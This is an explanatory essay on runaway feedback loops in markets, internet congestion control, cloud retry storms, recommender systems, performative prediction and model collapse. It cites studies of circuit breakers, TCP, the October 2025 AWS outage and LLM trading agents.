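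Whether the large sale caused the crash is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues cite an analysis by the data company Nanex, which argued that the fund's program only placed orders that waited for a buyer. Such orders would push prices down less than sales to existing bidders. Another study they cite found that half of the program's orders were of this kind and the other half were orders to sell immediately. That supports the regulators' account, but the program's sales were only 9% of the volume, so they could not have produced a crash without other traders' reactions.

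Many people credit the five-second pause with ending the crash because the recovery began right after it, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation. Reported prices for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, became increasingly out of date from about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed started labeling those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have stopped buying because they couldn't trust the prices, then returned once they knew which ones were out of date. Or the delay may have been just a symptom of the heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it casts doubt on the most famous success of a trading halt.

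### Price bands and market-wide halts

US markets have two main kinds of safeguard against a repeat. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the first, a system of price bands called "limit up-limit down" that the SEC approved in 2012. The bands block trades in a share at prices too far above or below its average over the previous five minutes. If trading can't resume within the band after 15 seconds, it is paused for five minutes. A band would have stopped Accenture from trading at one cent. The bands don't lower the gain of a loop, though, and because they follow the average price, a share can still fall a long way in steps.

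The second safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, dates from 1988. Under the current rules, all US share trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

The circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The times and index changes in the table come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

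| Date | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were partly judging their own system. The index never reached the 13% trigger, but on three of the four days it closed below the level that had set off the halt. Those lower closes don't show that the halts failed, because a pause can interrupt a loop between traders, but investors also had real bad news about the pandemic to react to.

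### When safeguards made things worse

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower and price bands caused 1,278 trading halts. Most involved exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and are traded like a share. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, they often couldn't tell what the basket was worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says that safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had kept nearly half of the shares held by ETFs from trading at the open. Those safeguards therefore helped to trigger the trading halts, which are also meant to protect the market. However, a large fund that tracks companies listed on Nasdaq, a different exchange, was also extremely volatile, so the late openings in New York can't be the whole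 explanation.

Some of the bands were also in the wrong place. If a fund had no trades in its opening auction, its first band was centred on the midpoint between the best opening bid and offer. Suppose a fund is worth $50, but the only opening bid is $20 and the best offer is $52. The midpoint is $36, so a band of 10% either side allows trades only between $32.40 and $39.60 and blocks trades at the correct price. According to an SEC document, the exchanges' analysis found that most of the halts were in securities without an opening trade, and the exchanges changed the rule in July 2016.

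China's stock market circuit breaker lasted less than a week. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both triggers on the first day. It reached the second seven minutes after trading resumed, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Three days later it reached the second trigger one minute after trading resumed, the German broadcaster DW reported, and the market closed within half an hour of opening.

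The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, who said the circuit breaker wasn't the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Analysts blamed triggers that were too low and too close together. The first two triggers were two percentage points apart in China, compared with six in the United States.

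### The magnet effect

The prospect of a trading halt can make a fall worse. If trading may soon stop for the day, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to sell now. Their sales push the price closer to the trigger, which gives others the same reason to sell. Through this magnet effect, a circuit breaker meant to stop a runaway raises the loop's gain near the trigger.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors anticipate a halt. In the model, prices become much more volatile and trading surges as the market nears the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support these predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their own upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards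 those limits was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of its circuit breaker's trigger.

Evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the US halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found wider gaps between buying and selling prices and more volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen most.

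The March 2020 halts are a weak test of the magnet effect, however. Three of the four began within six minutes of the market opening, one after a single second, so traders had almost no time to rush to sell before the halt. The next trigger was also six percentage points away. A magnet effect is more plausible in China, where the second trigger was much closer and reaching it would prevent investors from selling until the next day. It would also explain why the market hit the second trigger so soon after trading resumed, although continued selling on bad news could also have caused this.

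Triggering halts based on volatility instead of a price level might weaken the magnet effect, as it does in the mathematical model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

### Do trading agents built on LLMs herd?

LLM agents could make markets more or less stable, depending on which strategies they share. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put LLM agents into a classic experiment in which people trade an asset of known fundamental value and often create bubbles. Some markets contained copies of one model and others mixed several. The agents didn't reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's do. In *Machine Spirits*, by contrast, markets dominated by copies of a small model produced a bubble every time. Similar agents can bring the price back down if they all sell when it is above fundamental value, but they drive it further away if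 they all follow trends.

Both experiments gave the agents a known value to trade around, which traders in real markets don't have. The human version is also famous in economics, so the models may have learned from their training data how a sensible trader should behave in it.

Several studies suggest that LLMs make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, and equivalence is measured by how much averaging reduces error, this implies a correlation of about 0.68. Adding more forecasters would then barely help, since a hundred would be equivalent to less than 1.5 independent ones.

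The same correlation would matter much more for trading. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell 100 shares, with either choice equally likely. If they decide independently, the typical gap between purchases and sales is about 3,200 shares. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.68, the gap is about 82,000 shares, or 26 times as large. Real trades may be less correlated than forecasts, but synchronization can turn many small orders into something like the mutual fund's sale in 2010.

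More capable models may not solve this problem. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also describes a simulation in which LLM traders mispriced an asset together after reading the same misleading commentary, and the more capable models acted more alike.

A large sell order sets off a runaway crash only if the fall in price leads to more selling or drives buyers away. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading research, therefore treats flash crashes caused by similar agents as plausible but doesn't report any. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly warned that AI could lead firms to hold more correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks.

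*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* feeds decisions measured from real LLMs into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash. It also tests the controls that market rules require. None of the academic trading-agent designs it rated included those controls.

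## Why did internet senders speed up and slow down together, and what stopped it?

Trading halts interrupt a feedback loop from outside, but when a runaway loop developed on the internet in the 1980s, engineers changed the rule that every sender follows.

Computers send data over the internet in packets, which machines called routers pass along. When packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in a queue. Once the queue is full, the router drops new arrivals. The receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, and if the sender receives no acknowledgement within a set time, it sends the packet again. Nothing assigns senders a speed, so each one has to judge how fast to send by which packets are acknowledged.

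### The collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California's Berkeley campus, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels (1988) traced much of the trouble to the timers that decide when to resend a packet. As a network fills, a packet and its acknowledgement take longer to make the round trip, and that time varies more. They estimated that it can vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity, but the standard timer rule could handle only loads up to about 30%. Above that, senders retransmitted packets that were only delayed in a queue. The copies lengthened the queue, so more timers ran out and senders sent more copies. In this state, called congestion collapse, the network is busy but delivers very little new data.

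In their simplest model, the load L in one interval is the new traffic N plus a multiple γ of the previous load, which stands for traffic left over or resent:

L(t) = N + γ·L(t−1).

Here γ is the gain of the loop. At 0.5, the load levels off at twice the new traffic. Above 1, it grows exponentially.

Jacobson and Karels made several changes to software for the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the rules computers use to send data reliably. The new timers allowed for variation in the round-trip time, so they seldom ran out too early. If a resent packet was also lost, the sender's wait before each further attempt grew exponentially (exponential backoff). A new connection began with one packet in transit and doubled that number every round trip, whereas older software could start with a burst at 200 times the speed of the slowest link.

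Each sender has a window, the number of packets it may have in transit. On a connection that is already running, the sender adds one packet to the window every round trip and halves the window when a packet goes missing. On most routes, damage destroys far fewer than 1% of packets, so a missing packet usually means that a queue somewhere is full.

Jacobson and Karels warned that if senders raised their windows by a percentage, the result would "oscillate wildly", because they can fill a network quickly but its queues drain slowly.

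In a test, four transfers shared one slow link. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and total traffic swung up and down for about 20 seconds before staying close to the link's capacity.

### Why senders add but halve

The rule is called additive increase and multiplicative decrease. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) explained why it works, using a model in which each sender receives only a signal of whether the link is overloaded. A sender has no information about how many others share the link or how fast they are sending. The senders should still end up using most of the link and sharing it equally.

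Suppose two senders start at 10 and 70 packets per round on a link that can carry 100. Each raises its rate by 1 every round, and both halve their rates when the total reaches 100.

| Round | Rates before halving | Rates after halving | Gap after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 and 80 | 10 and 40 | 30 |
| 35 | 35 and 65 | 17.5 and 32.5 | 15 |
| 60 | 42.5 and 57.5 | 21.25 and 28.75 | 7.5 |
| 85 | 46.25 and 53.75 | 23.1 and 26.9 | 3.75 |

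The gap between the two rates starts at 60. Adding the same amount to both leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both halves it. If the senders instead subtracted a fixed amount after a loss, the gap would stay at 60. If they grew by a percentage and then halved, the faster one would always send seven times as much as the slower one. Chiu and Jain proved that, among linear rules using only this yes-or-no signal, the decrease must be purely multiplicative and the increase must include a fixed amount. The shares become equal fastest when the increase is purely additive.

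However, the rule that reduces the difference between the senders also keeps their total in a permanent cycle, climbing from 50 to 100 and then dropping back to 50. Some movement is unavoidable, because a sender can learn that capacity has become free only by trying to use it. Smaller steps would shrink the cycle, but the senders would take longer to reach the link's capacity.

The proof assumes that all senders get the same signal at the same time. Gorinsky and Vin call this a "well-known unrealistic assumption" in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* (2002). Chiu and Jain left open what happens when feedback is late or reaches senders at different times. Late feedback makes any such loop harder to stabilize, but different arrival times can help.

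### When everyone halves at once

The simplest router queue accepts packets until it is full and then drops whatever arrives. When it overflows, many connections often lose packets at once and all slow down together. Network engineers call this global synchronization.

Suppose ten senders each send 10 packets per round on a link that can carry 100. If all ten halve their rates together, traffic falls to 50 and takes five rounds to recover, so the link is 75% full on average. If only one sender halves its rate at a time, traffic falls to 95 and recovers in half a round, so the link is 97.5% full on average. Synchronization wasted even more capacity in the early 1990s, because a widespread version of TCP cut its window to a single packet after a loss.

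A long queue can hide the problem by keeping the link busy while the senders slow down. But if they all slow down together, the queue has to hold a full round trip's worth of data. On a 10-gigabit-per-second link with a quarter-second round trip, that is 2.5 gigabits. When a queue that size is full, every packet waits an extra quarter of a second.

Floyd and Jacobson (1993), in *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance*, proposed dropping a few packets at random before the queue fills. Random Early Detection (RED) keeps a running average of the queue's length, and in one of their simulations it worked as follows:

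- With an average below 5 packets, the router dropped nothing.
- Between 5 and 15, the chance of a drop rose with the average. At 10, it started at 1% after each drop, reached 2% once 50 packets had passed safely, and approached certainty after about 100.
- At 15 or more, the router dropped every arriving packet.

The chance of a drop rises as packets pass, so the drops are fairly evenly spaced in time. Senders also lose packets roughly in proportion to their traffic, and the router doesn't have to keep a record of each connection. If senders can respond to a mark, the router can mark packets instead of dropping them. In the simulation, four connections shared a link without global synchronization, and the queue never exceeded 40 packets. The link was 82% full on average once all four were active, so avoiding synchronization didn't recover all of the lost capacity.

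### Why RED was hard to tune

RED's averaging time, two thresholds and maximum drop rate have to suit the link and its traffic. Averaging over too short a time makes RED react to harmless bursts, while averaging over too long a time delays its feedback to senders. In the simulation, each new packet moved the average only 0.2% of the way to the current queue length, so the average reflected roughly the last 500 packets. With packets of 1,000 bytes, that is 0.4 milliseconds of traffic on a 10-gigabit link but four seconds on a 1-megabit link.

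RED also made little difference to how fast web pages responded until the load passed 90% of the link's capacity, as Christiansen, Jeffay and colleagues (2001) found in *Tuning RED for Web Traffic*. By 2015, RED's use on the internet was limited, according to *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management* (Baker and Fairhurst, 2015). In that document, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, withdrew an earlier recommendation to use RED by default. It still recommended that routers act before their queues fill, but with methods that tune themselves.

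CoDel, short for "controlled delay", is one such method. Nichols, Jacobson and colleagues argue in *Controlled Delay Active Queue Management* (2018) that the length of a queue is the wrong thing to measure. A burst that clears within one round trip does no harm, but a queue that never clears adds delay without getting more data through. If a route can hold 20 packets in transit and a sender keeps 25 outstanding, five are always waiting. CoDel therefore times how long each packet waits and finds the shortest wait over a recent interval, normally 100 milliseconds. If even that wait is above the target, about 5 milliseconds, the queue isn't clearing and CoDel begins to drop packets. Because both settings are times, they work on links of very different speeds.

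CoDel is part of Linux, although the IETF published it as experimental, not as a standard. Nichols and colleagues recommend fq_codel, a version that splits traffic into multiple queues. Another successor, PIE, drops packets at random and adjusts the drop rate to keep the waiting time near a target. The DOCSIS 3.1 standard requires a form of PIE in cable modems.

Other engineers changed the senders to respond to rising delay, because the queue is already full by the time a packet is lost. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* traces this idea to TCP Vegas in 1994, and lists Google's BBR among the designs Vegas inspired. BBR estimates a route's capacity and its shortest round-trip time, and sets its sending rate to match. BBR senders also synchronize, but they do so by design and around an empty queue instead of a full one. From time to time they cut their traffic together,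 which empties the queue and lets each of them measure the round-trip time without any queueing delay.

BBR hasn't displaced the older approach. CUBIC, the default in Linux and Windows, still cuts its window by a fixed proportion after a loss, though by 30% instead of half.

All of these rules depend on senders choosing to follow them. Floyd and Jacobson cite simulations in which senders that didn't follow the TCP rules got roughly 75% more data through than those that did, even with an early form of random dropping. Baker and Fairhurst reported no consensus on how to control such senders, and wrote that local congestion collapse was "by no means rare".

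### Many senders can drift apart unaided

Links shared by many connections may not need random drops to break up synchronization. In *Sizing Router Buffers*, Appenzeller, Keslassy and McKeown (2004) found that synchronization was common when fewer than 100 connections shared a link but very rare with more than 500. Small differences in round-trip or processing time were enough to keep the senders out of step.

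When n senders rise and fall independently, their swings mostly cancel, so the swing in total traffic grows with the square root of n. Total traffic grows with n, so the relative swing shrinks as 1/√n, and the queue can shrink by the same factor. A link with 10,000 connections needs about 1% of the queue space it would need if the senders were synchronized.

Appenzeller and colleagues admitted that they didn't know precisely when or why TCP connections synchronize. In some simulations with up to 1,000 connections, groups of senders still had cycles of the same length but backed off at different points in the cycle. Their result is therefore an observed pattern for varied connections on busy links. A home connection with a handful of users is much less protected from synchronization, and so is any large group whose members all react to the same event.

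### Timers that fall into step

Periodic timers can also synchronize without any overload. Routers regularly send each other updates about available routes, and each router used to start its timer for the next update only after finishing its current work. Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson showed in a separate study how this causes routers to send their updates at the same time.

Suppose each router takes 0.2 seconds to handle any update, its own or another's, and sets its timer for 30 seconds. Router A sends its update at time 0, and router B's timer runs out 0.1 seconds later. Each now has two updates to handle, so both finish at 0.4 seconds and restart their timers together. From then on they send at the same moment, and other routers whose updates overlap with theirs can join the group in the same way.

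Floyd and Jacobson found that adding a single router can turn completely unsynchronized traffic into completely synchronized traffic. Their remedy was to add jitter to the timers, for example by setting each one to a random length between 15 and 45 seconds instead of exactly 30. The jitter has to be large compared with the processing time, or the routers will synchronize again.

### Retry storms

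Resending failed requests is still standard practice in large computer systems, and it can still cause a collapse. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) call a breakdown a metastable failure if it sustains itself after its trigger has gone. It can happen without broken hardware or a software bug, and the root cause is often a feature added to make the system more efficient or more reliable.

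Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. It stops for ten seconds, so 8,000 requests pile up. Without retries, its spare capacity of 200 a second clears the backlog in 40 seconds.

Now suppose each client times out after one second and retries up to three times. New requests join the back of a long queue, so they time out as well. Each one turns into four, and the service receives 3,200 requests a second. It spends its time answering clients that have stopped waiting, so the queue never clears. The system has two stable states, one at 800 requests a second with no retries and one at 3,200 with every request retried, and a ten-second fault was enough to move it from the first to the second.

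Backoff and jitter change when retries arrive. If 10,000 clients fail at the same moment and all retry a second later, they overload the service again. Backoff without jitter only delays this, because the clients still retry together. If each client instead waits a random time of up to 50 seconds, about 200 retries arrive each second, which matches the spare capacity.

But spreading out the retries doesn't reduce their number. In the example, 800 new requests still arrive every second, and each still leads to four attempts. Jacobson and Karels noted in 1988 that exponential backoff can't guarantee stability if the supply of users is unlimited. A retry budget reduces the number of retries by limiting them to, for example, 10% of normal traffic. The service then never receives more than 880 requests a second, so any backlog eventually clears.

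Such failures also happen outside the largest companies. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports from organizations of many sizes and studied 22 metastable failures in depth. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021), writing on his blog, thinks the 2021 paper by Bronson and colleagues is important but overstates how new the idea is, since people in control engineering, health care and other fields already knew the problem well. Preventing failures that nobody has seen before is harder than fixing known ones, and Bronson and colleagues called it an open problem. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose combining mathematical models, simulators and test versions of a service to predict when it is vulnerable.

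### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region that lasted more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Computers find DynamoDB through an address record. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly produced new plans for this record, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. AWS ran more than one copy for reliability.

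Shortly before midnight, Pacific time, they undid each other's work:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which left the address record empty.

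No Enactor could repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand. This first failure came from a delay between a check and the action that depended on it, and was neither an oscillation nor a runaway.

DynamoDB's addresses were back by 2:25 am, but the outage had already disrupted EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. The program that manages EC2's physical machines holds a temporary lease on each one, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. The program had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it. At 4:14 am, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the managing computers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am, three hours after DynamoDB's recovery.

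The disruption had left a backlog of network settings, so new servers went into use before their settings arrived. Automatic health checks on Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, alternately failed and passed, so healthy equipment kept going out of service and coming back. This oscillation overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered another safeguard that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 am, engineers turned that safeguard off, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors.

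AWS planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also planned to improve EC2's throttling so that it admits new work based on the length of the queue, much as RED does with packets. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing error.

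## When do recommenders and their users drive each other to extremes?

A recommender system picks a few videos, posts or products for each person out of far more than anyone could look through. The system and its users form a feedback loop. People choose among the items they see, and the company retrains the system on those choices, so the new training data depend on what the old system showed. Someone who sees mostly football videos will click mostly on football, even if they would have liked cooking videos just as much.

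Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish two fears about this loop. In a filter bubble, people see more of what they already agree with, and in a rabbit hole, what they see also becomes more extreme over time. Only the rabbit hole is a runaway dynamic, but a stable filter bubble can still be bad for the person in it.

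### When clicks strengthen interests

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item typically rises after a click and falls when the user is shown the item but ignores it. In the paper's simulations, the system shows 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A user whose interest in an item is 0 has an even chance of clicking on it, and each showing changes that interest by at most 0.01.

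Suppose each click raises a user's interest in an item by 0.01 and each showing without a click lowers it by 0.01. If the interest is 0.2, the chance of a click is 55%, and one showing raises the interest on average by 0.01 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.001, to 0.201. The gain is therefore about 1.005 per showing, so a small interest doubles after about 139 showings. Once the user clicks almost every time, the interest rises by about 0.01 per showing. A mild dislike strengthens in the same way.

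Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that, under mild conditions, this happens if the system never stops showing the item. The recommender affects only the speed. Four of the five systems they simulated soon narrowed their recommendations to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth, which recommended at random, also changed users' interests, but much more slowly. More accurate information about a user's interests generally sped up the degeneration.

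These results depend heavily on how the model's users respond to what they see. In a simpler version, each showing of a topic multiplies the user's interest in it by 1 + k and adds a constant. The interest moves ever further in one direction if k is positive, settles if k is between −2 and 0, and swings ever more widely if k is below −2. Someone who gradually tires of a topic has a slightly negative k, so their interest settles. Which case describes real people is an empirical question.

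### How people become more alike without changing their tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, assume instead that tastes never change. Their 100 simulated users each choose one item per round, based on their own preferences and how high the item appears in the list. To measure how alike two users are, the researchers divide the number of items both have chosen by the number that at least one has chosen. They compare the result with that of an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true preferences.

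When each system was trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then recovered. When it was retrained every round for 90 rounds, users kept becoming more alike without getting any more value from their choices. This happened with every system except random recommendation. The users who got the least value from their choices also tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

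This happens because the systems treat the effects of their own recommendations as users' preferences. Nobody in this model becomes more extreme, so a researcher looking only for extreme content would miss the harm.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. A performative prediction influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

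Suppose a system predicts a population's average interest in a topic, and its prediction θ makes that average μ + εθ. Here μ is the average when the prediction is 0, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. The average of the data minimizes squared error, so each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, and ε is the gain of the loop. The table starts from a prediction of 0 and sets μ to 10.

| ε | Fixed point | Prediction after each retraining | Result |
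|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | settles |
| 1.1 | −100 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 | runs away |
| −1.2 | 4.5 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | swings ever more widely |

For more complex models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

In this general version, ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters, regardless of direction. The training error has a curvature of at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. The stronger the curvature, the less a shift in the data moves the best parameters. Each retraining leaves at most εβ/γ of the distance to the stable model. For squared error, β equals γ, so the limit on ε is 1, as in the table.

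Some loops above the limit still settle, but there is no general guarantee. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee also disappears if the error isn't curved enough or smooth enough.

Sudden reactions to a prediction can make a stable prediction impossible. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and all take it when the chance is lower. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays empty, so retraining changes the prediction to no jam. Everyone then takes the road and it jams. The predicted chance alternates between 100% and 0% forever, as in one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such sudden reactions are common in practice, because many decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

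Convergence can also lead to a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst possible choice for the system's owner. Suppose a platform promotes a topic at level θ, between 0 and 10, and people's interest in it is z = 0.8θ. The platform's profit is θ·z − θ²/2. If it treats z as fixed, its best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies the promotion by 0.8, and θ shrinks towards zero. Starting from θ = 10, the true profit, 0.3θ², falls from 30 towards zero. The platform could earn more by allowing for its influence on people's interests, but that would also give it a reason to change them deliberately.

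### Two systems and one population

Now suppose two systems retrain on the same population, each with ε = 0.6. Either alone would settle at a prediction of 25. Together, they make the average interest 10 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂. If both start at 0 and retrain at the same time, their predictions stay equal and rise to 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and then 74.4. Their combined gain is 1.2, so the predictions run away even though each system passes the test by itself. Retraining in turns doesn't prevent this, because both systems push the average interest in the same direction.

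This assumes the second system's influence adds to the first's. If the two instead split the same audience, so that each has an ε of 0.3, the total is still 0.6 and they settle. A regulator would therefore need to know whether people use a second platform as well as the first or instead of it.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study outcomes that move against predictions, as when drivers avoid a road that is predicted to be busy. Several models predict the same outcome from the same data, and each adjusts the weights it gives to different features. A model's influence is how strongly its prediction pushes the outcome the other way. They prove that the models converge if they learn slowly enough. But at any fixed learning rate, the system can become chaotic once the models' combined influence is large enough.

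In their simulation, two features have variances of 3 and 7, and the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. Near that point, each round multiplies a deviation by

1 − 4.2·η·(1 + L),

where η is the learning rate and L is the combined influence. Suppose each model has an influence of 1 and η is 0.05. With eight models the multiplier is −0.89, so the swings die out. With nine it is −1.1, and the stable point no longer attracts them. At a combined influence of 14, Piliouras and Yu found chaos, which persisted when the models learned from noisy samples. Halving the learning rate would make the stable point attract 14 models again, with a multiplier of −0.58.

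Like smoothing, slower learning can stop this overshoot but wouldn't stop the runaway of the two systems with ε = 0.6. The proof of chaos covers only a simple case, with two features and models that all learn at the same rate.

### Have real users run away?

A recommender responds to what a person watches, and the person responds to its recommendations. The gain of this feedback loop is the product of the strengths of the two responses, so a weak response on either side can prevent a runaway.

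Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested the recommender's contribution in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top one. The researchers did this for 125 histories and included far more heavy viewers of far-right videos than a random sample would.

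On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was largest for the most partisan viewers, and the videos didn't become more extreme as the bots kept watching. When bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

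This is strong evidence against a rabbit hole created by YouTube's recommender alone. It is less informative about the full loop between recommender and user, because a bot's tastes don't change, and earlier recommendations may already have shaped the real viewing histories. It also covers only the period after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. YouTube said those changes cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%, so the researchers may have studied a loop that the company had already weakened.

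Other audits have produced conflicting results. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed users, particularly right-leaning ones, towards ideologically extreme videos. Liu and colleagues cite related work that found a significant but slight increase in extremity as accounts followed more recommendations. By contrast, *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an audit of 800 political channels that found YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral ones.

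The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. An audit can show that recommendations are biased, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that it can't show whether users would have chosen something more extreme without the recommendations.

Liu and colleagues tested how people respond to recommendations in four experiments with 8,883 people, using a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, some participants saw recommendations that mostly matched the political side of the last video, while others saw an even mix. The fourth compared video sequences that became more extreme with ones that didn't. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, but the researchers found no substantial effect on political attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments could have missed a slow change, or one in a small group of vulnerable people.

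More recently, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the whole loop on X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but didn't significantly change party allegiance or hostility between supporters of the two parties. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable political effect.

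This asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following. Among those who had switched to the algorithm, even the chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. This is lock-in, because the effect can continue after the algorithm is turned off. However, people had chosen their original feeds, so unmeasured differences between the two groups may explain part of the asymmetry.

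The X results also look more like a steady push than a runaway. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as other users, instead of moving each group towards its own extreme. In μ + εθ, this resembles a change in μ more than a large ε. But the study surveyed users about policy and current events only at the end, so it can't show whether the shift was still growing.

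None of these studies found the runaway in political views that simulations can produce. The evidence is strongest for average users over short periods. Average results could still hide a few people whose loops have a gain above 1.

### Models that learn from each other's output

Developers can create a similar loop without any users by training language models on text that other models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that this training can degrade output over successive generations of models, with rare content disappearing first. They called this model collapse.

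Sampling alone can cause models to lose rare facts. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on a sample without the fact can't pass it on, and later generations can't recover it from that model's output. Another model's output can restore the fact only if that model retained it.

The loss of variety is easy to calculate for a bell curve. Suppose each generation fits a curve to 100 samples from the previous one by maximum likelihood. The expected variance shrinks by 1% each time, so half of it is gone after 69 generations. The process converges to a fixed point with no variety, rather than oscillating or growing without limit.

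Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on discarding old data. If each generation adds its samples to a pool that includes the originals, errors stay bounded. In the bell-curve example, generation t loses only 1/(100·t²) of the expected variance, and the total loss never exceeds about 1.6%. This holds even though the original samples make up only 1% of the pool after 100 generations.

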